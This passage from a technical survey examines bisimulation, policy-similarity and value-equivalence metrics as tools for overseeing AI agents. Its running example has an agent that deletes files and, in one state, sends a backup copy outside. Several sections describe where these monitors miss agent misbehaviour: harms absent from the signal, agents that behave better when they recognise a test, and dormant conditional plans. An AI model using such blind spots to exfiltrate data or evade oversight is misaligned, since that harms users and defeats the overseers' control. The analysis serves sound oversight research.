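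Castro and colleagues explain that bisimilarity, which compares states across all actions, neither implies on-policy bisimilarity nor follows from it. Two states can be bisimilar but not on-policy bisimilar if they offer identical options and the policy chooses differently in each. They can also be on-policy bisimilar but not bisimilar if their options differ but average out to the same result under the policy.

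### Why the distance limits the difference in value

What makes these metrics useful for oversight is a guarantee about value:

$$|V^{\pi}(s) - V^{\pi}(t)| \le d^{\pi}(s,t)$$

One can prove it by following the value and the distance through the same iteration. Let $V_n(s)$ be the expected discounted reward over the first $n$ steps from $s$, and let $d_n$ be the distance after $n$ rounds. Both start at zero, so the inequality holds at the start. Suppose it holds after $n$ rounds for every pair of states. Writing $s'$ and $t'$ for the random next states, we get

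$$|V_{n+1}(s)-V_{n+1}(t)| \le |r^{\pi}_s-r^{\pi}_t| + \gamma\,\big|E[V_n(s')]-E[V_n(t')]\big| \le |r^{\pi}_s-r^{\pi}_t| + \gamma\, W_{d_n}(P^{\pi}_s,P^{\pi}_t) = d_{n+1}(s,t)$$

The second inequality follows from the optimal transport plan, which pairs next states $x$ of $s$ with next states $y$ of $t$. The difference between the two expected values is the average of $V_n(x)-V_n(y)$ over these pairs. Each of these differences is at most $d_n(x,y)$, so their average is at most the average of $d_n(x,y)$ over the same pairs, which is $W_{d_n}$. The bound on value differences therefore holds in every round and in the limit.

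Ferns and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the all-actions metric and $V^*$, the value under the best possible policy. Both results guarantee that states a small distance apart have similar values, but states a large distance apart may also have similar values.

### Putting harm in place of reward

If $r$ is the harm signal, the on-policy distance bounds the difference in expected discounted harm between two states. With the all-actions metric, $V^*$ is the greatest expected discounted harm that any policy could cause, so the distance bounds the difference in worst-case harm.

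In the deletion example, the agent earns a task reward of 1 and then 0 from each of the states A, B and C, so with task reward as the signal, every on-policy distance is 0 and the metric puts all three states in one group. The harms are 0 then 0 from A, 1 then 0 from B, and 0 then 1 from C. With harm as the signal and a discount factor of 0.9, the iteration runs as follows.

| Round | A to B | A to C | B to C |
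|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The first round compares only the harm of the deletion, so it does not yet distinguish A from C. The second round also compares the next step, where the agent stops in A and sends the copy outside in C. This adds $0.9 \times 1$ to both distances that involve C, and further rounds change nothing. Anwer and colleagues obtain the same three numbers for a chain of three states in which the first leads to a reward, the second pays it, and the third pays nothing.

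The expected discounted harm is 0 from A, 1 from B and 0.9 from C. The guarantee is exact for A and B and for A and C. For B and C, however, the distance is 1.9 while the harms differ by only 0.1. When both the agent and the environment are deterministic, one can unroll the formula into a sum over steps:

$$d^{\pi}(s,t) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,|r_k - r'_k|$$

where $r_k$ and $r'_k$ are the signals $k$ steps after $s$ and $t$. The metric compares the two futures step by step, so harm now and harm one step later add up and don't cancel. This is useful for B and C, because in B someone has to stop the deletion and in C someone has to stop the sending. But it can also cause false splits. Suppose two runs end in the same harm of 1, and one of them arrives a step later because the agent reread a file. If the harm comes after five steps in one run and six in the other, the expected harms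 differ by 0.06, while the distance is 1.12.

The all-actions metric gives a different result. Suppose that in every state the agent could stop or send the backup copy after the deletion, and that sending does no harm in B because there is no copy.

| Pair | Difference in expected harm | On-policy distance | All-actions distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| A and C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
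| B and C | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

A and C have an all-actions distance of zero because each action would do the same damage in both states. An overseer who chose this metric because it sounds more cautious would therefore merge A and C, even though the agent behaves differently in them.

The all-actions metric fits decisions that shouldn't depend on trusting the agent, such as which permissions to grant in a given situation, or how to treat an agent that is new or may be following hidden instructions. The on-policy metric fits an agent whose behavior the overseer knows well. The overseer has to recompute it when the agent changes, and needs a record detailed enough to distinguish A from C, which may mean including some of the agent's internal state. If the overseer can tolerate more false splits, merging two states only when both distances are small is safer than relying on either one.

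### Harms that the signal leaves out

The choice of signal determines which differences the metric can detect. Suppose the overseer scores the loss of files but has never thought about disclosure. Sending the copy outside then has a harm of 0, and the on-policy distance becomes 0 between A and C, and 1 between B and each of the others. A and C are in one group again, and more data won't separate them.

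Sending a file leads to a different state of the world than stopping does, but the second term of the formula captures this difference only if the signal differs in those next states or somewhere later. Ferns and colleagues give an example with four states, only one of which can give a reward. If that reward is zero, all four states are bisimilar, whatever the transition probabilities are.

Many researchers use bisimulation because it discards whatever has no bearing on reward. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, use it so that a driving agent will model the traffic and ignore the leaves on nearby trees. A representation trained on the task reward may likewise discard whether a backup exists, because the reward is the same either way. An overseer who uses an agent's own bisimulation-based representation should therefore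 expect it to lack some of the facts that matter for harm.

Using several signals helps somewhat. If one number covers both lost and disclosed files, the distance between a state where the agent is about to destroy a file and one where it is about to leak a file may be zero. With a separate signal for each kind of harm, the overseer can compute a distance for each and use the largest. The overseer can also score events that often precede harm, such as data leaving the machine or a change to permissions, without knowing what the harm would be. This creates some false splits, because it separates states that lead to harmless uploads from states that lead to no uploads. The scores also cover only the kinds of event that somebody thought to list.

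Another weakness of the metrics above is that they use the expected signal at each step, so they treat a guaranteed harm of 0.01 and a 1% chance of a harm of 1 as the same if the next states match. The definition that Freed and colleagues use distinguishes these cases because it requires the whole distribution of rewards to match. An overseer who keeps the simpler formula can instead score severe harms much higher than their frequency alone would suggest.

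Discounting also gives late harms little weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, a harm 50 steps away has a weight of about 0.005, and agent sessions can run to hundreds of steps. Raising the factor to 0.99 increases that weight to about 0.6, but it also raises the largest possible distance from 10 to 100, requires about ten times as many rounds of iteration, and makes several of the guarantees below much looser.

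### Distances between histories

The states so far have been states of the world, which an overseer rarely observes directly, but the same definition can be applied to histories. Freed and colleagues treat two histories as equivalent if every action gives the same distribution of rewards after both, and the same probability of moving into each group of equivalent longer histories. Putting every history in its own group satisfies this definition trivially, so the useful relation is again the coarsest one that satisfies it.

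Their training method, VIBES, compresses each history into a short vector and trains that vector to predict the reward and the next vector as well as the full history does. If the networks can achieve this exactly and the training data cover all histories and actions, every optimal solution groups histories by a bisimulation relation. The encoder that Freed and colleagues use adds noise, so its vectors cannot match the full history exactly. For this case they prove a weaker result, that with flexible enough prediction networks, training minimizes the predictive information the vector loses. Neither result guarantees coarse groups, since a vector that kept the entire history would satisfy both.

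Another approach summarizes a history by a *belief*, a probability for each possible true state given everything observed so far. The agent updates the belief by Bayes' rule after each action and observation. Suppose one history makes it 95% likely that a backup still exists and another makes it 60% likely, and the agent will delete the files and stop in either case. The true states with and without a backup are 1 apart, as A and B are, so the Wasserstein distance between the two beliefs is 0.35. The expected harms are 0.05 and 0.40, which also differ by 0.35.

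Computing exact beliefs takes a full model of the environment. Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues (2023), in *The Wasserstein Believer*, learn a model and an approximate belief update, and prove that histories with close beliefs have close values under the best policy for the learned model. In simplified notation, the guarantee is

$$|V(h_1)-V(h_2)| \le K\,W(b_1,b_2) + \epsilon + E\left(\frac{1}{p(h_1)}+\frac{1}{p(h_2)}\right)$$

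where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the learned beliefs, $\epsilon$ is a margin that one may make as small as one likes, $K$ is a constant that depends on this margin, $E$ collects the errors of the model and the belief update, and $p(h)$ is how often the history occurs.

The last term is a serious problem for oversight because it grows as histories become rarer. If $E$ is 0.001 and a history occurs once in 10,000, that history alone adds 10 to the bound. With harms between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, total harm cannot exceed 10, so the bound rules out nothing. Nearly all histories from long agent sessions are rare in this sense. Avalos and colleagues also prove that the learned model gives accurate values on average over the histories the agent meets, but it could still be badly wrong about the few that end in harm.

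The method needs access to the true state during training. That is easy in a simulator and feasible for a coding agent in a test environment, where the overseer can inspect the disk. The benefit is that the beliefs can preserve old information. In one test, the agent had to name the suit of a card it had seen eight steps earlier. Avalos and colleagues compared three methods, and only theirs showed memory over such a span. An overseer faces a similar problem when a backup check happened many steps before the deletion.

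### Distances between environments

Overseers often study an agent in a test environment and then have to decide how closely to watch it in production. The metrics above compare two states of one decision process. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, extend the all-actions formula to a state $s$ of one process and a state $t$ of another:

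$$d_{12}(s,t) = \max_a\Big(|r_1(s,a)-r_2(t,a)| + \gamma\,W_{d_{12}}\big(P_1(\cdot\mid s,a),\,P_2(\cdot\mid t,a)\big)\Big)$$

The value guarantee carries over, so the optimal values of $s$ and $t$ differ by at most $d_{12}(s,t)$. Tao and colleagues also prove that the distance is symmetric and obeys a triangle inequality across three processes. For example, if a test state is 0.2 from a staging state, and the staging state is 0.3 from a production state, then the test and production states are at most 0.5 apart, and we can establish this without comparing the test and production systems directly.

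When both processes have the same states, there is a simpler bound on the distance between a state and its own copy. If the harms agree everywhere, it is

$$\max_s d_{12}(s,s) \le \frac{\gamma \bar{R}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,a}\text{TV}(s,a)$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the largest possible difference in harm at one step and TV is the total variation between the two transition distributions. With $\bar{R}=1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, a mismatch of 1% in the transitions allows a distance of up to 0.9. At a discount factor of 0.99, the same mismatch allows up to 99, on a scale that ends at 100. Tao and colleagues name this growth as the main limitation of their theory.

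Estimating the distance from samples is no easier. Tao and colleagues give a formula for a number of samples that is enough to reach a chosen accuracy. For processes with only 20 states, a discount factor of 0.9, an error below 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 600 million samples for every combination of state and action. This is a worst-case figure, and far fewer may be enough in practice, but without the guarantee. In simulations with 20 states and 5 actions, their new bounds were much tighter than earlier ones, but they generated the simulated processes at random, and real software environments have more structure.

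Bisimulation metrics also have an on-policy version, and the choice between it and the all-actions version matters for the same reason as with A and C. If a test environment copies production perfectly, the all-actions distance between matching states is zero, even if the agent recognizes the test and behaves better there. The on-policy distance would reflect the difference, but computing it requires observing the agent in production, which the overseer can't do before deployment.

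## Comparing states by the agent's actions: policy similarity

Bisimulation metrics miss any difference that never reaches their reward or harm signal. The policy similarity metric has no such signal. It compares the actions an agent takes in two states and in the states that follow them. Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it to help agents cope with unfamiliar versions of a task. For states $x$ and $y$, it is the function $d^*$ that satisfies

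$$d^*(x,y) = \text{DIST}\big(\pi^*(x),\, \pi^*(y)\big) + \gamma\, W_{d^*}\big(P^{\pi^*}_x,\, P^{\pi^*}_y\big)$$

This is the on-policy bisimulation formula with a difference in actions in place of the difference in rewards. $\pi^*(x)$ is the optimal policy's distribution over actions in $x$, and DIST is any pseudometric between such distributions. For separate actions, such as "stop" and "send", Agarwal and colleagues use total variation, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

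$$\text{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a)-q(a)|$$

The first term is 0 when the two action distributions are identical and 1 when they have no action in common. For continuous actions, such as the force a motor applies, it compares the average actions instead. The second term adds differences between later actions.

### Why rewards can be too strict or too lax

Agarwal and colleagues argue that comparing states by reward can be too strict or too lenient. To show how it can be too strict, they describe two small environments that differ only in their rewards. In both, the best course is to take action $a_0$ and then action $a_1$, after which the episode ends. Suppose each step gives a reward of 0.2 in one environment and 0.6 in the other, and the discount factor is 0.9. The on-policy bisimulation distance between the two starting states is then $0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.76$. The distance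 from the start of the low-reward environment to the middle of the high-reward one is only $0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.58$, although the agent needs a different action there. Under policy similarity, the two starting states are 0 apart, and the start and the middle are at least 1 apart.

Their main experiment, the jumping task, shows how comparing states by their rewards can be too lax. An agent moves right across a screen and has to jump at one exact distance from an obstacle. Each step earns 1, and reaching the right edge earns a bonus of 100. Two screens in which the agent is equally far from the start therefore lead to the same rewards, even if the obstacle is near in one and far in the other. Bisimulation puts them at distance zero, while policy similarity separates them because the agent has to jump at different times.

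Only part of this argument applies to oversight. Someone transferring a skill can ignore the size of each step's reward, but if the rewards represent harms, values of 0.2 and 0.6 may well call for different levels of oversight. The concern about laxness does apply, because two states can have the same measured harm even though the agent acts differently in them.

### How far a small distance can be trusted

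Suppose we know the optimal policy in one environment and want to act in another. In each new state $y$, we could find the closest known state $\tilde{x}_y$ and do what the optimal policy does there. Let $\tilde{\pi}$ be this borrowed policy and $Y_t$ the state it reaches after $t$ steps from $y$. Theorem 1 of Agarwal and colleagues limits how far the borrowed actions can stray from the optimal ones:

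$$E\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, \text{TV}\big(\tilde{\pi}(Y_t),\, \pi^*(Y_t)\big)\right] \le \frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}\; d^*(\tilde{x}_y, y)$$

The constant accounts for mistakes that lead to further mistakes. If the borrowed policy differs from the optimal one by $\delta$ at some step, it adds $\delta$ to the sum directly. It also changes which states come next, which adds at most $2\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$ because the rest of the sum can never exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. The total is at most $\delta(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$.

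With a discount factor of 0.9, the constant is 19. The left-hand side can't exceed 10, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below $1/(1+\gamma)$, or about 0.53. If the agent and the environment are deterministic, two states whose actions first differ $k$ steps from now are at least $\gamma^k$ apart. The bound is then informative only if at least the first seven actions match. With a discount factor of 0.99, at least the first 69 must match. Even if only the eighth action differs, the bound at a discount factor of 0.9 is 9.1, close to the maximum of 10. The result is much more useful at distance zero, where it guarantees that the borrowed policy is optimal.

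Computing $d^*$ requires the optimal policy in the new environment, which is what one is trying to find, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme is impractical. They use the theorem to motivate learning an embedding that might carry over to new environments. The theorem has a more serious limitation for an overseer, because it bounds the difference in actions but not the harm.

### Training the embedding

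The training method works on pairs of training environments. It computes the distances between states along an optimal run in each, then turns every distance into a similarity between 0 and 1:

$$\Gamma(x,y) = e^{-d^*(x,y)/\beta}$$

For each state $y$ in one run, the most similar state $\tilde{x}$ in the other run becomes its partner. All other states $x'$ in that run serve as contrasts. The network then learns by reducing the loss

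$$-\log \frac{\Gamma(\tilde{x},y)\,e^{\lambda s(\tilde{x},y)}}{\Gamma(\tilde{x},y)\,e^{\lambda s(\tilde{x},y)} + \sum_{x'} \big(1-\Gamma(x',y)\big)\,e^{\lambda s(x',y)}}$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which depends on the angle between them, and $\lambda$ sets how sharply the loss responds to it. Reducing the loss pulls $y$ toward its partner and pushes it away from the contrasts. The weight $1-\Gamma$ protects contrasts in which the agent behaves as it does in $y$: at distance zero the weight is zero, so nothing pushes the two apart. In the jumping task $\beta$ is 0.01, and a distance of just 0.05 already gives a similarity below 0.01. In practice, only near-exact matches count as similar.

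The network trains on this loss alongside its main objective. In the jumping task, that objective is to imitate the optimal actions.

### The jumping task

The obstacle can be in 26 positions and the floor can have 11 heights, which makes 286 tasks. Agarwal and colleagues trained on 18 of them and tested on the other 268. Most test tasks lie between training tasks on the "wide" grid and outside their range on the "narrow" grid. All three methods in the table use data augmentation, which here means randomly changing the colors and textures of the training images. The figures are the average share of test tasks solved over 100 runs.

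| Method | Wide | Narrow | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| augmentation alone | 50.7% | 33.7% | 71.3% |
| with on-policy bisimulation | 41.4% | 17.4% | 33.4% |
| with policy similarity | 87.0% | 52.4% | 83.4% |

These 2021 results come from a small network trained on only 18 jumps, so they are evidence about the metrics, not about what agents can do today. Policy similarity performed best on all three grids, including the two not used to tune the methods. Without augmentation, however, it solved only 33.6% of the wide grid and 9.3% of the narrow one.

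The metric alone doesn't explain the gain. Agarwal and colleagues also trained each metric with a squared loss, which pushes the distances between embeddings to match the distances under the metric.

| Metric (wide grid) | Squared loss | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| on-policy bisimulation | 41.4% | 23.1% |
| policy similarity | 17.5% | 87.0% |

Three of the four combinations did worse than augmentation alone. With the squared loss, most states at distance zero under policy similarity still had distant embeddings. An overseer who groups states by their learned embeddings therefore has to check the embeddings as well as the definition of the metric.

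A variant with colored obstacles comes closest to the oversight problem. The agent has to jump over a red obstacle but run into a green one. Augmentation by random recoloring teaches the network to ignore color, so it merges states that need different actions. All methods solved at least 99.6% of the green tasks, but augmentation alone solved 6.2% of the red ones. Adding policy similarity raised that to 29.8%, and policy similarity without augmentation solved 37.9%.

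### Later tests

*Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation* (Bertran, Talbott and colleagues, 2022) tested the embeddings on six simulated robot tasks with a moving camera and videos playing in the background. Adding policy similarity to an augmentation method raised the average score on all six tasks, for example from 142 to 379 on a walking task. Adding reward-based bisimulation lowered the average score on five.

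However, Bertran and colleagues traced much of that difference to an estimation error. Both methods sample actions independently for the two states being compared, so a state can have a positive distance from itself. After they corrected this, comparing rewards and comparing actions worked about equally well, so comparing actions is not better in general. The error shouldn't arise in the jumping task, where the environment and the optimal policy are both deterministic. Comparing actions probably works better there because the rewards are uninformative.

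The method also needs expert policies for the training tasks and a user-supplied distance between actions, as Mazoure, MacAlpine and colleagues (2021) point out in *Cross-Trajectory Representation Learning for Zero-Shot Generalization in RL*. Their own method needs neither, and they report that it generalizes better on Procgen, a set of video games with automatically generated levels.

Games of this kind also produce false splits. *Improving Zero-shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning using Generalized Similarity Functions* (Mazoure, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2021) reports two levels of Procgen's Climber that had nearly identical underlying states and values, yet the same trained policy acted very differently in them, with an average total variation of 0.44. When several routes are equally good, the agent's choice of route is weak evidence about its situation. An overseer would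 see the same kind of false split when an agent completes one harmless chore in two ways.

Liang, Chen and Liu (2023), in *Sequential Action-Induced Invariant Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, object that comparing one action at a time is not enough, and train their network to predict sequences of actions. The second term of the policy similarity metric already accounts for later actions, which weakens their objection. Their method beat four others on six control tasks, but the four did not include policy similarity embeddings.

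### From the optimal policy to the actual one

Agarwal and colleagues use the optimal policy because they want to teach an agent what to do, whereas an overseer needs to predict what the agent will actually do. Suppose the optimal policy in the deletion example confirms the deletion and then stops in states A, B and C. Every distance under $d^*$ is then zero, so the metric merges C with A and B even though the actual agent sends the backup copy outside.

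An appendix to the same paper contains the version that oversight requires. It attaches a policy to each state:

$$d\big((x,\pi_1),(y,\pi_2)\big) = \text{DIST}\big(\pi_1(x),\pi_2(y)\big) + \gamma\, W_d\big(P^{\pi_1}_x,\, P^{\pi_2}_y\big)$$

If both policies are the agent's actual policy $\pi$, this gives a distance $d^{\pi}$ between two states as the agent really behaves in them. With one state and two versions of an agent, it measures how much an update has changed the agent's behavior from that state onward. Agarwal and colleagues also use it to limit the error from using the wrong policy:

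$$|d^*(x,y) - d^{\pi}(x,y)| \le d\big((x,\pi^*),(x,\pi)\big) + d\big((y,\pi),(y,\pi^*)\big)$$

The right-hand side adds up how far the agent departs from the optimal policy, starting from each state. The agent doesn't depart from it when starting from A, but when starting from C it departs at the second action, which contributes 0.9. The two metrics can therefore differ by up to 0.9 on this pair, and they differ by that full amount. The substitution makes little difference for an agent that nearly always acts optimally, but oversight is meant for the cases where the agent doesn't act optimally.

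Agarwal and colleagues computed the distances in the jumping task from policies that took the wrong action up to 40% of the time, and the embeddings still generalized almost as well. But these policies had the same error rate in every state, so the result doesn't show that the choice of policy hardly matters in general. Uniform errors mainly shrink the distances and leave the same states closest to each other. The experiment didn't test an agent that misbehaves only in certain states, and such an agent would change which states are close.

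For language-model agents, comparing the model's activations in each state is a substitute that takes less computation. *BiPACE* (2026) describes a training method that clusters an agent's steps by their activations in a late layer, on the premise that observations the policy handles alike lie close together there. The clusters change as the policy changes. However, they don't directly compare future actions, and as Allchin's probes showed, activations can contain no information about the task phase.

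### Which states the metric merges

With the agent's actual policy and a discount factor of 0.9, the distances in the deletion example are as follows.

| Pair | Actions in the two states | Policy similarity | On-policy bisimulation with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | confirm, stop / confirm, stop | 0 | 1 |
| A and C | confirm, stop / confirm, send | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B and C | confirm, stop / confirm, send | 0.9 | 1.9 |

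The metric separates A from C because their second actions differ completely, which adds $0.9 \times 1$ to the distance. It would separate them even if the overseer had never thought of disclosure as a harm, whereas the bisimulation distance would then fall to zero. This is the main reason to compare actions. However, the difference must appear in behavior that the agent has some chance of reaching, so a conditional plan whose trigger never occurs leaves the distance at zero.

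A and B are at distance zero even though the agent destroys the only copy of the files in B. A more careful agent would check for a backup and ask the user before deleting in B, so the metric would separate the two states. The metric treats them as the same only when the agent ignores the missing backup, which is when someone most needs to step in.

Pavse and Hanna (2023), in *State-Action Similarity-Based Representations for Off-Policy Evaluation*, found the same weakness in a tiny grid world. When they computed policy similarity for the policy they wanted to evaluate, the resulting groups did not match the true values of the actions. Their own metric, which compares rewards under that policy, reproduced the groups of equal value exactly.

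The metric separates two task phases if the agent acts differently in them, for example if it is carrying a mug to the cabinet in one and still has to fetch it in the other. But if the agent chooses its action from the current observation alone, and that observation is the same in both phases, the first term is zero and any difference can come only from what happens next.

Like bisimulation, the metric can split states over trivial differences in timing. Suppose an agent is about to run five different commands, and in one of two otherwise identical sessions it first rereads a file. The metric then compares each command with the wrong one, and the first five comparisons alone add up to a distance of 4.1. After the reread, the slower session's state exactly matches the other's starting state, so the split is brief.

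Total variation also weighs actions only by their probability, regardless of how serious they are. If the agent in C sent the copy only 1% of the time, A and C would be 0.009 apart. The overseer can choose a different DIST, for example one that places "send outside" 100 units from "stop" and two ways of listing a folder zero units apart. A and C would then be 0.9 apart again. Someone has to decide in advance which actions are dangerous, although this is easier than foreseeing every harmful result. No choice of DIST separates A from B unless the description of the action includes its effect, such as "delete the only copy", and writing that description requires information about consequences.

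### From comparing agents to comparing states

A recent method compares whole agents by the actions they would take. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura et al., 2026) starts from a fixed set of recorded sessions and computes how probable each recorded action is under each agent, given the history before it. The logarithms of these probabilities, minus their average for that agent, become the agent's coordinates on the map. Because the method reuses the recorded sessions, a new agent can be added to the map without running any sessions of its own.

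For eight models, Fujikawa and colleagues also measured directly how much the agents' own sessions differed. The map ranked the 28 pairs of models by difference in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.95), but overestimated the differences, typically by a factor of 7.5. In a test with 100 models, neighbors on the map took more similar actions in ALFWorld than models with similar success rates did. The theoretical guarantee covers only agents that are already close, and the map can't show differences in situations that the recorded sessions never reach.

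To compare two states, an overseer would keep the agent fixed and vary the history. The overseer would first list candidate actions that make sense after both histories, describing them so that different file names don't count as different actions, and then compute the probability of each action after each history. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the first term of the metric. For A and C that term is zero, so the overseer has to continue the comparison past the deletion. Continuing requires the next observation, from a simulator or a restored copy of the environment, and the number of branches grows with every step.

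Reading probabilities directly would make rare actions much easier to find. If an agent sends the copy once in 1,000 runs, an overseer would need to sample about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, while a single calculation can give the probability. But the overseer needs access to log-probabilities, which some commercial interfaces don't provide. And if the agent writes out its reasoning before it acts, the probability depends on that reasoning, so the overseer has to average over many samples of the reasoning, which loses part of the advantage.

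## Comparing states by their value: value equivalence

Bisimulation metrics and policy similarity compare two futures step by step, while value equivalence compares only their totals. With harm in place of reward, two states are equivalent if they have the same expected discounted harm, even if that harm comes about in different ways or at different times. The idea was first developed to answer how much of an environment an agent's model has to get right.

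### Models that give the same updates

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model has to be right only about the calculations someone will use it for. A model here is a set of predicted rewards and transition probabilities. The calculation is the *Bellman update*, which takes a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, and looks one step ahead:

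$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = E\big[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\big]$$

Here $a$ is the action the policy chooses in $s$, and $s'$ is the next state. Repeating the update from any starting $v$ leads to the policy's true value function. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$ if they give the same update for every policy in $\Pi$ and every function in $\mathcal{V}$.

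Suppose a cleanup command can leave a folder clean, leave it half cleaned, or destroy it. The function $v_1$ gives the later harm of these outcomes as 0, 0.5 and 1. The function $v_2$ is 1 if the folder is left half cleaned, because only then does someone have to rerun the command, and 0 otherwise. Three models have the same immediate reward but different probabilities for the outcomes.

| Model | Clean | Partial | Destroyed | Average of $v_1$ | Average of $v_2$ |
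|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true model | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| model 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| model 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only $v_1$, all three models are acceptable, including the one in which the command never destroys anything. Adding $v_2$ leaves only the true model, because the two averages and the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 determine all three probabilities.

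Enlarging the set of policies has a similar effect. If the only policy in $\Pi$ always runs the cleanup command, an acceptable model may predict anything for an "archive" command. A second policy that archives the folder adds equations for that command. Grimm and colleagues show that with $m$ independent policies, each new independent function adds $m$ equations in every state. In a finite process, enough policies and functions leave only the true model, or no model if the true one wasn't among the candidates.

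Small sets are useful because a simple model may satisfy them. In two small tasks, Grimm and colleagues limited the models' capacity and compared value-equivalent training with the usual method of fitting the observed transitions. Planning with the value-equivalent models worked better in every comparison, especially when capacity was most limited.

### Proper value equivalence and MuZero

The 2020 definition leaves someone to choose the functions. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, remove that choice by applying the update over and over. In the limit the starting function no longer matters, and the requirement becomes

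$$\tilde V^{\pi}(s) = V^{\pi}(s) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every } \pi \in \Pi$$

where $\tilde V^{\pi}$ is the policy's value according to the model. Many different models can meet this requirement even when $\Pi$ contains every policy. In a small grid of four rooms, one such model allowed diagonal moves that the real environment forbids, yet it gave the right value for every policy. *VPFlow* (2026), a planning method built on this principle, describes the freedom geometrically: a predicted state doesn't have to match the real one, only to lie on the same level set of the value function, meaning among the states with the same value.

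Planning with a properly value-equivalent model gives an optimal policy if $\Pi$ contains every deterministic policy. If $\Pi$ omits even one, that policy may be the best, and the model may undervalue it.

State C from the deletion example shows what can go wrong when $\Pi$ is small. Its value of 0.9 comes entirely from the second action, sending the backup copy outside. A model that assigns a harm of 0.9 to the deletion and then ends the session is properly value equivalent for the agent's actual policy, although it puts the harm at the wrong step. The error shows up once $\Pi$ also includes the policy that deletes the files and stops, which has a true harm of 0 but a predicted harm of 0.9. An overseer who blocks the sending in effect replaces the agent's policy with this one, so a model fitted only to the agent's own behavior could make an effective intervention look useless.

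MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, has a similar limitation. It plans with a learned model trained to predict rewards, values and its own moves, but not the next screen. Under a smoothness assumption, Grimm and colleagues prove that a simplified version of MuZero's training loss bounds the squared error in proper value equivalence, but only for the policy that collects the data. When they also trained the model on the values of past policies, the median score across 57 Atari games rose slightly.

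### From models to states

Value equivalence compares two models of one environment, whereas an overseer wants to compare two states. It can still be applied to states, because merging them creates a model that treats the group as one state with averaged rewards and transitions. The merge is safe for evaluating a policy if the policy has the same values in this model as in the original environment.

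It does so whenever the merged states have equal value. Each state $s$ satisfies

$$V^{\pi}(s) = r^{\pi}_s + \gamma \sum_{s'} P^{\pi}_s(s')\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

If the left-hand side is the same for two states, then so is any weighted average of their right-hand sides, and the old values still solve the equation for the merged model. The natural distance is therefore

$$d_V(s,t) = |V^{\pi}(s) - V^{\pi}(t)|$$

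If the values within each group differ by up to $\varepsilon$, the merged model's error is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, by a similar argument. With a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of 0.1 allows an error of up to 1, because small errors can add up over successive steps. An overseer who estimates each state's harm directly from logs, without using the merged model for prediction, avoids this accumulation. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) likewise shows that grouping states with similar optimal action values limits how much value an agent loses by planning with the groups.

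### The ladder of abstractions

A grouping of states has to meet weaker requirements for evaluating one policy than for choosing between policies. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) arranged the possible groupings in a hierarchy in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same three researchers, summarizes it. An *action value* $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards.

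| What grouped states must share | What the grouping discards | Is planning with the groups always optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| the whole model: rewards, and chances of reaching each group | details that affect neither | yes |
| action values under every policy | differences in dynamics that leave these values alone | yes |
| action values under the best policy | what actions are worth under other policies | yes |
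| the best action and its value | what the other actions are worth | yes |
| the best action only | all values | no |

Walsh and colleagues illustrate the coarser equivalences with a grid world whose states have four features: two coordinates, a color and a counter. Preserving the optimal action values requires both coordinates and the color. Preserving the best action and its value requires only the two coordinates. Preserving the best action alone requires only one coordinate, but planning with just that coordinate produces a worse policy.

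Merging two states can lead to a bad decision one step earlier, even when the same action is best in both states by the same margin. *Decision-Centered Abstractions via Orthogonal Estimation of Difference-of-Q Functions* (2024) gives an example in which two actions have values 4 and 7 in one state and 0 and 3 in another, so the second action is better by 3 in both. Suppose that, one step earlier, the agent can move to the first state for no reward or to the second for a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first move is worth $0.9 \times 7 = 6.3$ and the second $1 + 0.9 \times 3 = 3.7$. After the merge, both moves lead to the same state, so the second move looks better by 1.

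Exact bisimulation is the top rung. Proper value equivalence is one rung below if $\Pi$ contains every policy. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes properly value-equivalent models as abstractions that preserve action values for the policies in $\Pi$. Policy similarity doesn't fit neatly into this ranking. Two states at distance zero under the optimal policy share their best action now and later, which is stricter than the bottom rung, but they may have very different values. The distance $d_V$ is looser than the second rung because it considers one policy and doesn't compare actions separately.

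The ladder mostly describes what an environment makes possible. A and C are at distance zero under the all-actions metric, so they share a group on the top rung. They also share a group on the lower rungs, as long as the policies considered treat grouped states alike. Telling A and C apart requires comparing their values under the policy the agent actually follows.

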